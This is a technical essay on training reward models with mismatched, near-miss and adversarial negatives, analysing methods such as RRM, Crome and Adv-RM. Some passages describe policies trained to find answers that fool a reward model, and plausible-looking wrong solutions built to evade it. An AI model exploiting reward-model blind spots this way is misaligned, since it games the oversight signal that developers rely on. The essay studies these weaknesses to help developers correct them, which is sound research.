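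The argument fails if the two answers come from different pools, as when a developer always pairs a chosen answer with a rejected answer from another prompt. In Liu and colleagues' data, the chosen answer was longer in about 60 per cent of the original pairs, so a model that simply prefers the longer answer would probably score above 50 per cent on the new pairs too. The same problem arises if a strong model wrote the prompts' own answers and a weak model wrote the answers taken from other prompts. In either case, the developer would be teaching the artefact again with pairs intended to remove it.

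RRM avoids this by pairing each prompt's chosen and rejected answers with both chosen and rejected answers from other prompts, always labelling the prompt's own answer as preferred. Some of these pairs favour the features of chosen answers and others penalise them equally, so the effects cancel over the eight pairs.

The filter disturbs the balance, probably in a helpful direction. It keeps the pairs that the first model ranked wrongly, and these should often be pairs in which length or some other artefact made the answer from another prompt look better. In the remaining pairs, the artefact should therefore occur more often in the rejected answer. This fits the final training set, in which Liu and colleagues found that chosen answers were slightly shorter on average than rejected ones.

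### The original pairs still contain the artefact

Liu and colleagues state as a proposition that training on the original and extra pairs together removes the causal arrow from the artefacts to the preference, rather than only reducing their effect. Their proof is that such an arrow would contradict the labels of the extra pairs. But the original pairs still make up about 29 per cent of the training data, and the artefact predicts the winner in them as well as before.

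In the original data, the planted phrase occurs in 10 per cent of chosen answers and, ignoring natural uses, in no rejected ones. The table gives the exact average number of pairs per example in which only one answer has the phrase, assuming that the extra pairs come from the same altered answers and that nothing has been filtered yet. Each tie counts as half a win for each side.

| Pairs | Phrase on the winning side | Phrase on the losing side |
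|---|---|---|
| 1 original pair | 0.10 | 0 |
| 8 mismatched pairs | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 6 tied pairs | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| All 15 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

The phrase is on the winning side in every original pair, but only 53 per cent of the time over all 15 pairs. This still leaves it a small advantage, which the filter might remove or even reverse.

That calculation describes a model that ignores the prompt. A model that detects relevance can use the phrase as a tie-breaker. Let its score be M·T + a·A, where T is 1 if the answer belongs to the prompt, A is 1 if the answer has the phrase, and M and a are weights. When M is much larger than a, the model ranks all eight mismatched pairs correctly. These pairs then contribute almost no gradient, while the original pair continues to increase a.

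For such a model, the ties are what limits a. They push it back towards zero, because they ask for equal scores even when only one foreign answer has the phrase. The loss on the original and tied pairs is lowest when

```
σ(a) = (0.10 + 0.29) / (0.10 + 0.58) ≈ 0.57,   so a ≈ 0.3
```

The phrase would then give a 57 per cent chance of winning between two otherwise equal answers.

A more flexible model could avoid even this limit. With the score T·(M + a·A), the phrase counts only if the answer belongs to the prompt. Two foreign answers both score 0, as the ties require, and the prompt's own answer beats any foreign one. Between two relevant answers, the phrase can still raise the score by as much as the human data support. None of the extra pairs contradicts this, because each includes at least one foreign answer. In use, the reward model mostly compares relevant answers, where the artefact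 would remain.

So the proposition doesn't hold in general, but the planted-phrase test shows that the method helps in practice. One pass of training may not produce the conditional rule "ignore this phrase unless the answer is relevant", because "ignore this phrase" is simpler and the filter supplies many pairs that favour it. A more informative test would measure how much an artefact changes the margin between two relevant answers of equal quality, before and after adding the extra pairs.

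### Ties under irrelevant prompts

Ties have one advantage over mismatched pairs with a winner. With m for the margin between the two answers, the Bradley–Terry version of the loss for a tie is

```
loss = −½ log σ(m) − ½ log σ(−m)

d(loss)/dm = σ(m) − ½
```

The loss on a tie is lowest when the margin m is 0, and its gradient grows as the model scores one answer further above the other. The gradient weight is 0.38 at a margin of 2. An ordinary mismatched pair becomes easy as soon as the model detects the topic, but topic doesn't distinguish two equally irrelevant answers, so the model has to stop responding to the other differences between them.

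*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a training method that places a pair of answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Crome also trains on pairs that contain deliberately degraded answers, so an overall improvement cannot be credited to the ties alone. Like RRM's ties, Crome's would not stop a model from learning the conditional rule, because the model can treat the two answers as equal under the unrelated question and still prefer the longer one under their own.

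Labelling pairs as ties also treats every quality that doesn't depend on the prompt as an artefact, but some of these qualities are good reasons to prefer an answer. Most people would prefer a line from a recipe to instructions for making a weapon as a response to the leap-year question, although neither answers it. RRM labels this pair a tie. It can also label a dangerous answer as the winner, as with the request for help with a burglary.

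Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They suggest using a separate safety model to discard extra pairs whose winning answer is unsafe, or having a language model check the labels against rules on safety, style and factual accuracy. A safety check on winning answers would take little compute, but it would miss some ties between a safe and an unsafe answer. Checking every label with a language model would catch more of them, but the extra pairs were attractive because they didn't need a judge.

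## Reward models trained on mismatched text alone

Fan and colleagues used no preference pairs, unlike RRM, which added mismatched pairs to about 700,000 ordinary ones. They trained reward models only to score the true continuation of a web text above continuations from other texts, and the models became better at choosing between on-topic answers in RewardBench 2. This is the strongest evidence so far that mismatched pairs can teach a reward model more than whether an answer is on topic. But the large gains came from batches in which, according to Fan and colleagues, many of the rejected continuations came from the same web page as the prompt. Most of the gain disappeared when the batches were made of unrelated passages.

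### Seven thousand pieces of web text

The text comes from FineMath and InfiMM-WebMath, two collections of math web pages. One FineMath page contains a problem about finding the height of a room with a 24-by-48-foot floor and a space diagonal of 56 feet, followed by the answer (16 feet) and a list of similar problems about boxes and rooms. If the prompt stops partway through that list, the chosen answer is whatever comes next on the page. The rejected answers are the second parts of the other pieces in the batch. Nobody has marked any of this text as good or bad, and much of it doesn't answer a question.

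The training budget was 11 million tokens. Hugging Face's *reward-scaling* page lists about 7,000 rows for each of the two datasets, which matches 11 million tokens cut into pieces of 1,536. Comparing every prompt with every continuation in its batch turns these few pieces into many comparisons:

| Batch size | Batches in one pass | Comparisons in one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 900 | about 50,000 |
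| 16 | about 450 | about 107,000 |
| 32 | about 220 | about 222,000 |

At the largest batch size, training updates the weights only about 220 times, assuming one update per batch. Training this short could work by strengthening a feature for correctness that the language model already has.

Some of the labels are bound to be wrong because Fan and colleagues cut the text without regard to page boundaries. A prompt and its "true" continuation can come from different pages, and then the chosen answer is no better than the rejected ones.

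### The centring penalty

To keep the model from becoming overconfident on such noisy labels, Fan and colleagues add a penalty on large scores to the in-batch loss:

```
penalty = c × average over i of
          [ r(x_i, y_i)² + average over j ≠ i of r(x_i, y_j)² ]
```

The penalty makes it costly for the model to lower its loss by stretching the scores. For a single pair, the cheapest way to get a margin of m is to score the two answers m/2 and −m/2. The total loss is then

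```
−log σ(m) + c·m²/2,    which is lowest where σ(−m) = c·m
```

If c were 0.01, the best margin would be about 3.4 instead of infinity. The penalty also limits the prompt-dependent offset, because adding 100 to every score under one prompt would greatly increase the penalty. Hong and colleagues' penalty on the sum of the scores in a batch would not limit the margin, since scores of 50 and −50 add up to zero.

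The average margin levelled off after 1.5 to 2 million tokens, or 30 to 40 batches at a batch size of 32, both with and without the penalty, but at a much lower value with it. Accuracy on RewardBench kept rising until the end of training, so the models were still learning something useful after the average margin stopped growing.

### Gains over the untrained start

Most of the experiments started from Llama-3.2-3B, a language model without instruction tuning, and added a scoring layer with random weights. The table gives the percentage-point gains on RewardBench 2 over that untrained starting point. Each row after the first changes one part of the standard recipe.

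| Training | Math | Safety | Other subsets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: FineMath, batch of 32, cuts anywhere, centring | +16.1 | +5.4 | +7.4 | +7.7 |
| Batch of 16 | +10.7 | +8.3 | +7.7 | +6.7 |
| Batch of 8 | +9.6 | +3.4 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| InfiMM-WebMath instead of FineMath | +14.2 | +4.4 | +5.1 | +5.3 |
| No centring penalty | +16.9 | +5.9 | +8.6 | +6.4 |
| Cuts only between sentences | +4.6 | +1.7 | +3.5 | +0.8 |

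The 16.1-point gain on Math is the most impressive, because all four answers to a Math question attempt the same problem and a model that only detects topic cannot choose among them. The subset has 183 questions, so the gain amounts to about 29 more correct choices.

These are all peak gains, however. Fan and colleagues tested each model repeatedly during training and reported the best result in each column, and these results came from different points in training. With a batch of 16, for instance, the average rose by 6.7 points, less than the gain in any of the three groups that make it up, so no single version of the model could have produced all four numbers.

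A developer has to choose one version without knowing its test results, so they should expect a smaller gain than these. Taking the highest of many noisy measurements also produces a gain even when a model has learned nothing. A model that guesses on 183 questions with four answers has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the +4.6 on Math in the last row could be mostly luck, but the +16.1 is too large for that.

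The scoring layer's random starting weights can also affect the measured gain. Reversing the sign of every weight gives an equally likely start that ranks all answers in the opposite order, so one start can do better than guessing and another worse, and a gain measured from a worse start looks larger. The 3B model finished at 36.2 per cent on RewardBench 2 after a gain of 7.7 points, so it started at about 28.5 per cent, slightly above the 25 per cent expected from guessing on most subsets. An unlucky start therefore does not seem to explain the average gain, though the start could still affect the gains on individual subsets.

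The choice of web text made a moderate difference. FineMath also works better than InfiMM-WebMath for ordinary language-model training, which its creators attribute to better mathematical content. It is not obvious why better mathematics would help a reward model that needed only to recognise topics.

### When the rejected text comes from the same page

In the run with the smallest gain, Fan and colleagues cut the text only between sentences. They think this mattered because it changed which pieces shared a batch. Keeping sentences whole within a length limit means discarding many stretches of text, and the remaining pieces in a batch come from unrelated pages. When cuts can fall anywhere, the text stays continuous, and a batch often contains several consecutive pieces of one page.

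For the page about the room, a rejected continuation could then be a later part of the same list of problems. It shares the true continuation's topic, style and vocabulary, so the model has to work out which part comes next. A continuation from a page about probability would be much easier to reject. ALBERT's sentence-order task was harder than next-sentence prediction for the same reason.

The optimum of the loss is another reason to expect a difference. If the rejected answers come from the same page as the chosen ones, any given topic is equally common in both groups, so it earns little reward.

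Fan and colleagues infer that the negatives were harder from how the batches were put together. They report no measure of hardness, such as the share of rejected continuations that came from the prompt's own page or the model's accuracy on the pairs in each setting. At least two other things also changed.

Cutting a text mid-sentence leaves an unfinished sentence at the end of the prompt, and usually only the true continuation completes it. This could make the pairs easier, because the model can check whether the two halves fit grammatically. It could also teach the model to pay attention to the end of the prompt, which might help on real questions. The run with whole sentences lacked this clue.

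Discarding stretches of text also changes what the model is trained on, and perhaps how long the pieces are, so some of the lost gain could come from worse or less varied text. Fan and colleagues could separate these explanations with two more runs. One would cut anywhere but never put pieces of the same page in the same batch, and the other would cut between sentences but keep neighbouring pieces together.

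The batch-size results don't fit the explanation neatly either. If a page fills four consecutive pieces, each prompt has at most three rejected continuations from its own page, or 3 of 7 in a batch of 8 and 3 of 31 in a batch of 32. Hard negatives would then make up a larger share of the smaller batch, which gave the smaller gain. Larger batches may have helped for another reason, such as averaging over more prompts, which makes each update less noisy.

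Harder negatives are still the most plausible explanation, given similar results in pretraining and document search. If so, the +7.7 gain is weak evidence about random mismatches. A developer who draws rejected answers from a large collection of unrelated prompts has a setup closer to that of the run that gained 0.8.

### Choosing among a policy's answers

Best-of-N selection is a better test of usefulness than a benchmark of prepared answers. Fan and colleagues sampled up to 32 answers per prompt from Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The four tasks were GSM8K (school math word problems), MATH500 (harder competition math problems), ToxiGen (classifying statements as hateful or not) and IFEval (following explicit instructions).

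The reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved the selected answers on all four tasks, most clearly when a larger Llama model wrote them. The one built on Llama-3.2-3B helped little when the 1B model wrote the answers. Two Skywork reward models, trained on 26 million curated preference pairs, were usually better. But the Qwen-based model beat at least one of them in several comparisons on MATH500 and ToxiGen, which is a good result for a reward model trained on 7,000 pieces of unlabelled text.

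The centring penalty mattered more here than on the benchmark. With the penalty, the highest accuracy over all values of N on GSM8K answers from the 8B model was 5.4 points above the untrained reward model's (5.2 in the paper's text). Without it, the gain was 2.8 points. The centred model's accuracy rose with N and then levelled off, while the accuracy of the model trained without the penalty peaked at a small N and then fell below that of choosing an answer at random.

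Reporting the highest accuracy over all values of N hides this failure, because it includes N = 1, where there is only one candidate and the reward model has no effect. If a reward model lowered accuracy at every larger N, the reported figure would still be the accuracy at N = 1. A developer who plans to choose among 32 candidates needs the accuracy at N = 32.

Fan and colleagues suspect that uncentred models give extreme scores to a few bad answers, and that a larger set of candidates is more likely to include one. All the candidates share a prompt, so removing the offset would not change their order, and centring must have helped by changing how the model ranked them in some other way. The comparison covers only one task and one policy, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

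### Reinforcement learning with an untrained reward model

Fan and colleagues also used the Qwen-based reward model to train two policies, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method related to PPO. For each prompt, the policy writes eight answers. GRPO subtracts their average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. The policy then becomes more likely to write the answers that scored above average. Neither the prompt-dependent offset nor the overall scale of the scores affects the result.

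An important control was the same Qwen model with a random, untrained scoring layer. The table gives the policies' accuracy on test problems, in per cent.

| Source of the reward | MATH, 3B policy | GSM8K, 3B policy | MATH, 8B policy | GSM8K, 8B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.8 | 78.9 | 42.3 | 87.6 |
| Untrained Qwen 7B | 39.9 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 87.9 |
| Qwen 7B trained on web text | 42.0 | 82.3 | 43.7 | 88.6 |
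| Skywork, Llama 3B | 43.9 | 81.9 | 46.5 | 88.4 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 41.9 | 83.3 | 44.7 | 88.2 |

In the first column, the web-trained reward model raised the 3B policy's accuracy on MATH by 15.2 points, while the untrained control raised it by 13.1. Training on mismatched text therefore accounts for only 2.1 points of the gain. In the other columns, it adds 1.1, 0.9 and 0.7 points.

Surprisingly, even an untrained reward helps. The scoring layer was random, but its input was the internal state of a capable, instruction-tuned model, so it may by chance have favoured clearer or more complete answers. Reversing the sign of every weight would have made it reward the opposite. The policies were also limited to 512 tokens per answer. A policy that learned to finish within that limit would score higher without reasoning any better, and a fairly crude reward might be enough to teach it to do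 so.

The trained reward model beat the untrained one in all four columns, so a real benefit is likely, but it is small. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the 8B policy's gain of 0.7 points is about nine questions. Fan and colleagues also report the best of five training epochs, chosen by score on the test questions, which favours runs whose scores fluctuate more.

### How much the starting model contributes

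Training on the same kind of text led to very different scores, depending on the language model underneath:

| Starting model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Best listed model of similar size, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 60.0 | 33.2 | 64.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.6 | 36.2 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 70.0 | 46.2 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.8 | 57.0 | 68.8 |

Fan and colleagues point out that all four models rank in the top ten for their size on RewardBench 2. But the 1B model is third in a group of only four, 31 points behind a Skywork model built on the same Llama model. Even the 7B model scores below Skywork's 0.6B model, which reaches 61.3. Reward models evidently learn a great deal from curated preferences that they don't learn from these web pairs.

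The starting model also makes more difference than the training. The two 3B models are 10 points apart on RewardBench 2, while the largest average gain Fan and colleagues report for any starting model is 7.7 points. Taken literally, that maximum implies that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored at least 49.3 before training, with a random scoring layer, which is almost twice the level of guessing.

Both Qwen models had also been instruction-tuned, so they had already been trained on many examples of good answers. A reward model built on one of them uses no new human labels, but it still reflects earlier ones. Llama-3.2-3B is the cleaner test of what web text alone can teach, and its final score was 36.2.

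These results fit the idea that the training draws out knowledge already in the language model. About 220 updates on web pages are unlikely to add much mathematical knowledge to a 3B model, but they could train its scoring layer to use the model's existing knowledge of whether a calculation follows from a problem. A weaker language model has less of this knowledge to draw on.

### Web text before human preferences

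Developers could also train a reward model on mismatched text before training it on human preferences. Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tried a version of this in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They added a stage called "preference model pretraining" between ordinary language-model training and training on human comparisons, using pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia's edit history. They found that reward models then needed fewer human comparisons to reach a given accuracy.

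Those pairs also came from the web, but they were not mismatched. On Stack Exchange, for example, both answers responded to the same question, and readers' votes determined which was better. Anthropic was reusing judgements people had already made for other reasons, whereas the pairs made by Fan and colleagues contain no judgement of quality.

In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead pretrain a reward model to measure how different two policies are.

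Fan and colleagues tested their own version by training three models on the same mixture of four public preference datasets. One started from Llama-3.2-3B, one from the same model after further training on web text, and one from Meta's instruction-tuned version. The table gives the gains on RewardBench 2 in points.

| Starting point | Math | Safety | Other subsets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
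| Original model | +19.7 | +8.1 | +1.6 | +6.5 |
| Original model after web text | +21.4 | +24.4 | +2.0 | +10.4 |
| Instruction-tuned version | +19.4 | +22.6 | +7.8 | +13.1 |

Training on web text first raised the average gain by 3.9 points. Almost all of the improvement was in safety, which is odd because the web pages were about mathematics. The experiment had no control run that continued next-word prediction on the same pages, so part of the benefit could come from training on more text rather than from comparing continuations. Instruction tuning was the better preparation overall, and many developers already start from an instruction-tuned model.

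### A follow-up with images

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, released in October 2026 by five of the seven researchers who wrote the web-text paper, extends the approach to images and captions. One of its experiments trained a 2B vision-language model to prefer an image's own caption to one written for another image. The captions came from a collection of 70,000, so most of the rejected ones described something unrelated.

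The model reached 99 per cent accuracy on pairs like those it was trained on. On Multimodal RewardBench it scored 55.9 per cent, while the original model, with no reward training, scored 56.3 by judging answers by their probability. A model trained mostly on altered versions of the image's own caption scored 58.2. In a similar experiment with generated images in place of captions, training on images made from other prompts did not improve the reward model's benchmark accuracy, whereas training on images made from a slightly altered prompt raised it by about 3 points.

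The result agrees with the small gain from unrelated passages of web text. The researchers derive that such pairs teach only which topics go with which images, the same limit that applies to text. Captions from other images make up only 15 per cent of the negatives in their final recipe. The +7.7 comes from one team's runs of the web-text experiment, which no independent group appears to have repeated yet.

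## Hard negatives: answers that are almost right

How hard a negative is depends on the reward model as well as the text. A natural measure is the pair's gradient weight, σ(−margin), which is the probability the current model assigns to the wrong order. If a model scores "29 days" 5 points above "28 days", the pair's weight is 0.007, so "28 days" is an easy negative for that model even though the two answers look similar.

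*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three solutions to one math problem. The paper's reward model scored the correct solution 3.21, an ordinary wrong solution −3.13, and a wrong solution designed to look sound 3.34. The correct solution's margins over the two wrong ones are 6.34 and −0.13, so the gradient weights are about 0.002 and 0.53. The sound-looking solution therefore has about 300 times the weight of the ordinary wrong one.

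The same pairs can be much harder for one model than for another. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) studied text encoders, which turn texts into lists of numbers. They wanted two opinions to count as similar if the same person would agree with both. Their test has 875 items, each with a person's opinion, a reworded version of it, and a version that keeps most of the words but reverses the stance. One public encoder, sentence-T5-XL, rated the reworded version as closer to the original than the reversed one in 48.3 per cent of cases, while another, BGE-large, did so in only 6.3 per cent. On people's real ratings and votes, the two encoders' results were much closer, at 65.2 and 59.2 per cent.

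Hardness also differs from closeness in meaning to the correct answer. "Twenty-nine" means the same as "29 days", so it is correct and shouldn't be a negative at all. A strange text that resembles no correct answer can be a hard negative if the reward model happens to overrate it. Hardness is different from low quality too. A garbled reply is bad but easy to reject, while "28 days" is harder to reject and would be a good answer to a question about ordinary years.

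### What a near miss teaches

The term "near miss" goes back to Patrick Winston, whose 1970 program learned concepts such as "arch" from arrangements of toy blocks. If an arrangement failed to be an arch in only one way, for instance because the two pillars touched, the program could identify that difference as the one that mattered. A random heap of blocks differs from an arch in too many ways for the program to identify which differences matter.

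Something similar happens in a reward model. Take again a score built from two features, T for being on topic and C for being correct, but let T be five times as strong:

```
score = a·5T + b·C                            (a and b start at 0)

"29 days" against "Lima":       margin = 5a + b
"29 days" against "28 days":    margin = b
```

Each training step on the random pair raises a five times as much as b. When that pair's margin reaches 8, b is only about 0.3, and the model gives "29 days" a 58 per cent chance of beating "28 days". The random pair's gradient weight is then 0.0003, while the near miss has a weight of 0.42, more than 1,200 times as much. The near miss's gradient changes only b, because both answers are on topic and T cancels. The factor of 5 is illustrative, but the outcome is similar whenever the network represents topic much more strongly than correctness.

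Near misses can also make a model rely less on misleading cues such as shared words. Blair and colleagues prove a result of this kind for the Bradley–Terry loss. Write the margin as P + λN, where P comes from what should decide the comparison, N comes from wording, and λ is the weight on wording. Then

```
loss(λ)         =  average of −log σ( P + λN )
slope at λ = 0  =  average of −σ(−P) · N
```

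Suppose that, for any given P, wording favours the wrong answer on average. Then N is negative on average and the slope is positive. The loss is convex in λ, so it keeps rising as λ increases, and every weight in the range 0 ≤ λ < 1 gives a lower loss than λ = 1.

A hard negative can repeat more of the question than the right answer does, as when "In a leap year, February has 28 days" is paired with the correct "29 days". In a random pair, the right answer usually repeats more of the question. When it does, the slope of the loss is negative at a wording weight of 0, so training increases that weight.

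### Five kinds of hard negative

Developers make hard negatives in several ways, which differ in what the rejected answer has in common with a good one:

| Kind | Example for the leap-year prompt | In common with a good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to a similar prompt | "28 days", from a question about ordinary years | topic, form and quality of writing |
| Correct answer with one fact changed | "29 days. The extra day keeps the calendar in step with the Moon." | almost all of the text |
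| A model's own mistake | "February has 28 days in a leap year." | the prompt and the author |
| Sound-looking reasoning with a wrong result | "A leap year has 366 days and the other eleven months have 338, which leaves 28." | the form of a valid argument |
| Answer found by attacking the reward model | "Great question! Leap years are **fascinating**, and February is special." | a high score |

In the second example, the changed fact is the Moon, because the extra day actually keeps the calendar in step with the seasons. In the fourth, the other eleven months have 337 days in total. The last example is invented to score highly with a reward model that overrates praise and bold type.

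### Answers to a similar prompt

Like a randomly mismatched answer, an answer to a similar prompt has no fault in its own text, so a reward model can reject it only by comparing it with the prompt. But comparing topics isn't enough here, because the two prompts share a topic.

*The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2024) introduced Contrast Instructions, a test made from prompts that share many words but need different answers. A reward model should score each answer higher with its own prompt than with the similar one. Ordinary reward models of the time did much worse than people on this test. The best models have since improved a great deal, judging by one that scored 98.4 per cent in 2025 on RewardBench 2's Focus subset, which is built in a similar way.

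Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) used hard negatives for training in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. A language model answers a user's instruction, and this becomes the chosen answer. The model then writes a closely related instruction with a different meaning, and a good answer to that instruction becomes the rejected one. They did this for 20,582 instructions that called for reasoning.

They trained a language-model judge, which writes out its reasoning and then names the better answer, instead of a reward model that outputs a score. For each pair, they sampled 15 judgements and trained on one that picked the intended winner. If none did, they dropped the pair. This removes pairs that are too hard for the current judge, along with some with wrong labels. RRM's filter instead removes pairs that are too easy.

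After five rounds, Llama-3-70B-Instruct's average RewardBench score had risen from 75.4 to 88.3. Its accuracy rose from 58.9 to 84.2 per cent on Chat Hard and from 69.2 to 91.5 on Safety, but only from 78.5 to 81.0 on Reasoning. Part of the Chat Hard gain may come from familiarity with this kind of negative, because that subset also contains answers to slightly different instructions.

Wang and colleagues also tried asking the language model directly for a bad answer to the original instruction. Training on those answers gave an average of 80.7, compared with 83.8 for the altered instructions. The starting score was 75.4, so altering the instructions accounts for about 3 of the 8 points gained. A model asked to write badly probably leaves signs of it in the text, whereas an answer to the altered instruction is a real attempt to answer that instruction. Malik and colleagues' finding that reward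 models catch deliberate errors more easily than unprompted ones is consistent with this.

### One fact changed

Crome, the method from Srivastava and colleagues, trains reward models on pairs of answers that differ in one quality. The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy or clarity. It then rewrites a good answer to make it worse in one of them while changing as little else as possible, and the rewrite becomes the rejected answer. It also improves weak answers in one quality, and the original becomes the rejected answer. Srivastava and colleagues keep only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model ranks wrongly or with low confidence.

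If the only difference between two answers is a false statement, length and tone can't explain why one of them lost. In practice, rewriting an answer to add a flaw often changes other things too. For example, making an answer less clear may also make it longer. Crome counters this by also pairing the same two answers with an unrelated question and labeling them a tie.

Srivastava and colleagues also trained reward models with RRM's mismatched pairs on the same preference data, so their experiment is one of the few that compare random and near-miss negatives in reward models. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in per cent for models built on Gemma-2-9B-IT with the Bradley–Terry loss.

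| | Ordinary pairs | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.3 | 97.2 | 96.3 |
| Chat Hard | 58.9 | 69.2 | 65.8 |
| Safety | 69.3 | 73.1 | 84.1 |
| Reasoning | 91.2 | 94.4 | 95.7 |
| Average | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |

This comparison covered six setups, using three starting models and two reward model designs. In all six, Crome beat RRM by 6.5 to 12.4 points on Safety and by 1.4 to 10.0 points on Reasoning. On Chat Hard, each method won three times. RRM's mismatched pairs were therefore about as good as Crome's near misses at weakening surface preferences, but worse at teaching a model to spot harmful answers or faulty reasoning.

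In a best-of-N test, each reward model chose among answers that Gemma-2-9B-IT wrote to RewardBench's prompts, and GPT-4 compared the chosen answers. With 32 candidates, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 45.5 per cent of the time and RRM's 22.0 per cent, and judged the rest ties. With 4 candidates, it preferred Crome's choice 28.0 per cent of the time and RRM's 14.1 per cent.

Crome's advantage comes only partly from the near misses. A version of Crome without ties did worse than every version that had them. The advantage also depends on the strength of the rewriting model. On the 9B model that compares two answers directly, Crome led RRM by 5.3 points on average when Gemini did the rewriting, but by only 2.6 with the weaker Gemma-3-27B-IT. Crome also has the added cost of generating every rewrite, which RRM avoids because it needs no language model to write its pairs.

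### A model's own mistakes

A model's wrong answers to checkable questions can serve as negatives, so no one has to invent mistakes. The chosen answer can come from the same model, so the reward model can't pick it out by differences in style between authors. If that model is also the policy whose answers the reward model will score, the training pairs closely resemble the comparisons the reward model will make in use.

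Di and colleagues trained a reward model with 4 billion parameters on correct and incorrect solutions to math problems. They tested it on pairs of solutions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote for MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The reward model picked the correct solution 81.4 per cent of the time. Qwen3-4B, the language model it started from, scored 48.5 per cent as a judge, and GPT-4.1 scored 72.7 per cent. This shows that a small model can learn to recognise real mistakes, but Di and colleagues didn't train a version on easier negatives for comparison.

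Some mistakes make harder negatives than others. Sampling temperature controls how often a model picks less probable words. At high temperature, a wrong answer may be an accident in which an odd word derails the calculation. At low temperature, the model mostly picks the most probable words, so a wrong answer is more likely to reflect a stable misconception. Users will also see these mistakes most often.

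### Sound-looking reasoning with a wrong result

The same 4B reward model was right on 98.9 per cent of 14,181 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, so ordinary mistakes had become easy for it to detect. Di and colleagues then trained a second model to write mistakes that the reward model would not catch. They call the results Plausible Negative Samples.

The second model, the generator, learns through GRPO, but its reward favours wrong answers:

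```
correct format, wrong result:   1 + λ_r · R + λ_c · Q
correct format, right result:       λ_c · Q
incorrect format:              −1
```

R is the reward model's score for the solution, and Q is a language model's rating of the solution's reasoning. Both are scaled to between 0 and 1. The two λs are fixed weights. The format rule stops the generator from getting a wrong result too easily, such as by leaving out the final answer.

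In an analysis by another language model, most of the ordinary mistakes were logical errors, such as a step that doesn't follow. The generator's mistakes were more often false facts or misused theorems inside a coherent argument. In the leap-year example, the subtraction is correct and only the figure of 338 days is false.

The reward scores for these solutions were also distributed much more like those for correct solutions than the scores for ordinary mistakes were. But the generator had been trained to raise its score from that same reward model, so the closeness shows that the training worked. Its mistakes might be easier to detect with a different reward model.

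Di and colleagues used the solutions to train policies with DPO, starting from three models already trained with reinforcement learning. They used each model's own correct solutions as the chosen answers. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
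| then DPO with ordinary mistakes | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| then DPO with plausible mistakes | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

(The averages in the paper are lower because they divide the sum of seven scores by eight.) Plausible mistakes gave better results than ordinary ones for all three policies, and ordinary mistakes made all three worse.

However, the gain over reinforcement learning alone is small. The abstract gives an average improvement of 2.03 per cent, but the 7B model's average rose by only 0.5 points, or about 1.2 per cent. All of that gain came from ARC, a benchmark of school science questions, where accuracy rose by 4.8 points. The model's average on the other six benchmarks fell by about 0.2 points.

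Another experiment isolates plausibility a little better. Di and colleagues removed R from the generator's reward, so its answers no longer had to score well with the reward model. They then applied DPO to the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 33.3 per cent before training, 34.5 after training on the full method's mistakes, and 32.3 after training on the less plausible mistakes generated without R.

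They didn't train the reward model itself on the new mistakes, although it had scored at least one of them above a correct solution. Training it on them would have been the most direct test of whether such negatives improve a reward model.

### Answers found by attacking the reward model

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) introduces Adv-RM, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train a policy to search for poor answers that the reward model scores highly. These answers then become rejected answers in further training of the reward model, which is meant to correct its blind spots before another policy exploits them.

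Answers of this kind needn't be almost right. The reply that praises the leap-year question never gives a number of days, and a person would reject it at once. It is hard only for a reward model with a particular weakness. Once training removes that weakness, the developer has to search for another.

The method is therefore especially relevant to reinforcement learning, where training also pushes the policy toward high scores and may find the same weaknesses. Answers that exploit these weaknesses should be less common in best-of-N selection with a small N, because the policy hasn't been trained to produce them.

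### Easy and hard negatives compared directly

Most of these methods change several things at once. Three other experiments vary the difficulty of the negatives more directly, but none of them involved training a reward model in the usual sense.

Blair and colleagues trained a text encoder, with the Bradley–Terry loss. Language models wrote all of the training examples. Each has an opinion where a reward model would have the prompt, a statement that agrees with it as the chosen answer, and one that disagrees as the rejected answer. They varied the two statements separately:

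- An easy chosen statement repeats most of the opinion's words, and a hard one expresses the same view in different words.
- An easy rejected statement opposes the opinion in different words, and a hard one keeps most of the words but reverses the view.

They used the same 2,000 opinions throughout, trained on 750 examples at a time and repeated each run with five random seeds. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 50.

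| Chosen statement | Rejected statement | Real ratings and votes | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| no training | no training | 65.2 | 48.3 |
| easy | easy | 64.3 | 71.1 |
| hard | easy | 66.0 | 74.1 |
| easy | hard | 66.8 | 78.9 |
| hard | hard | 68.5 | 79.9 |

Replacing only the rejected statement with a hard one raised accuracy on the hard test by 7.8 points, from 71.1 to 78.9. Replacing only the chosen one raised it by 3.0 points. The hard negative therefore contributed most of the gain on this test, but on real ratings and votes the encoder did best when both were replaced.

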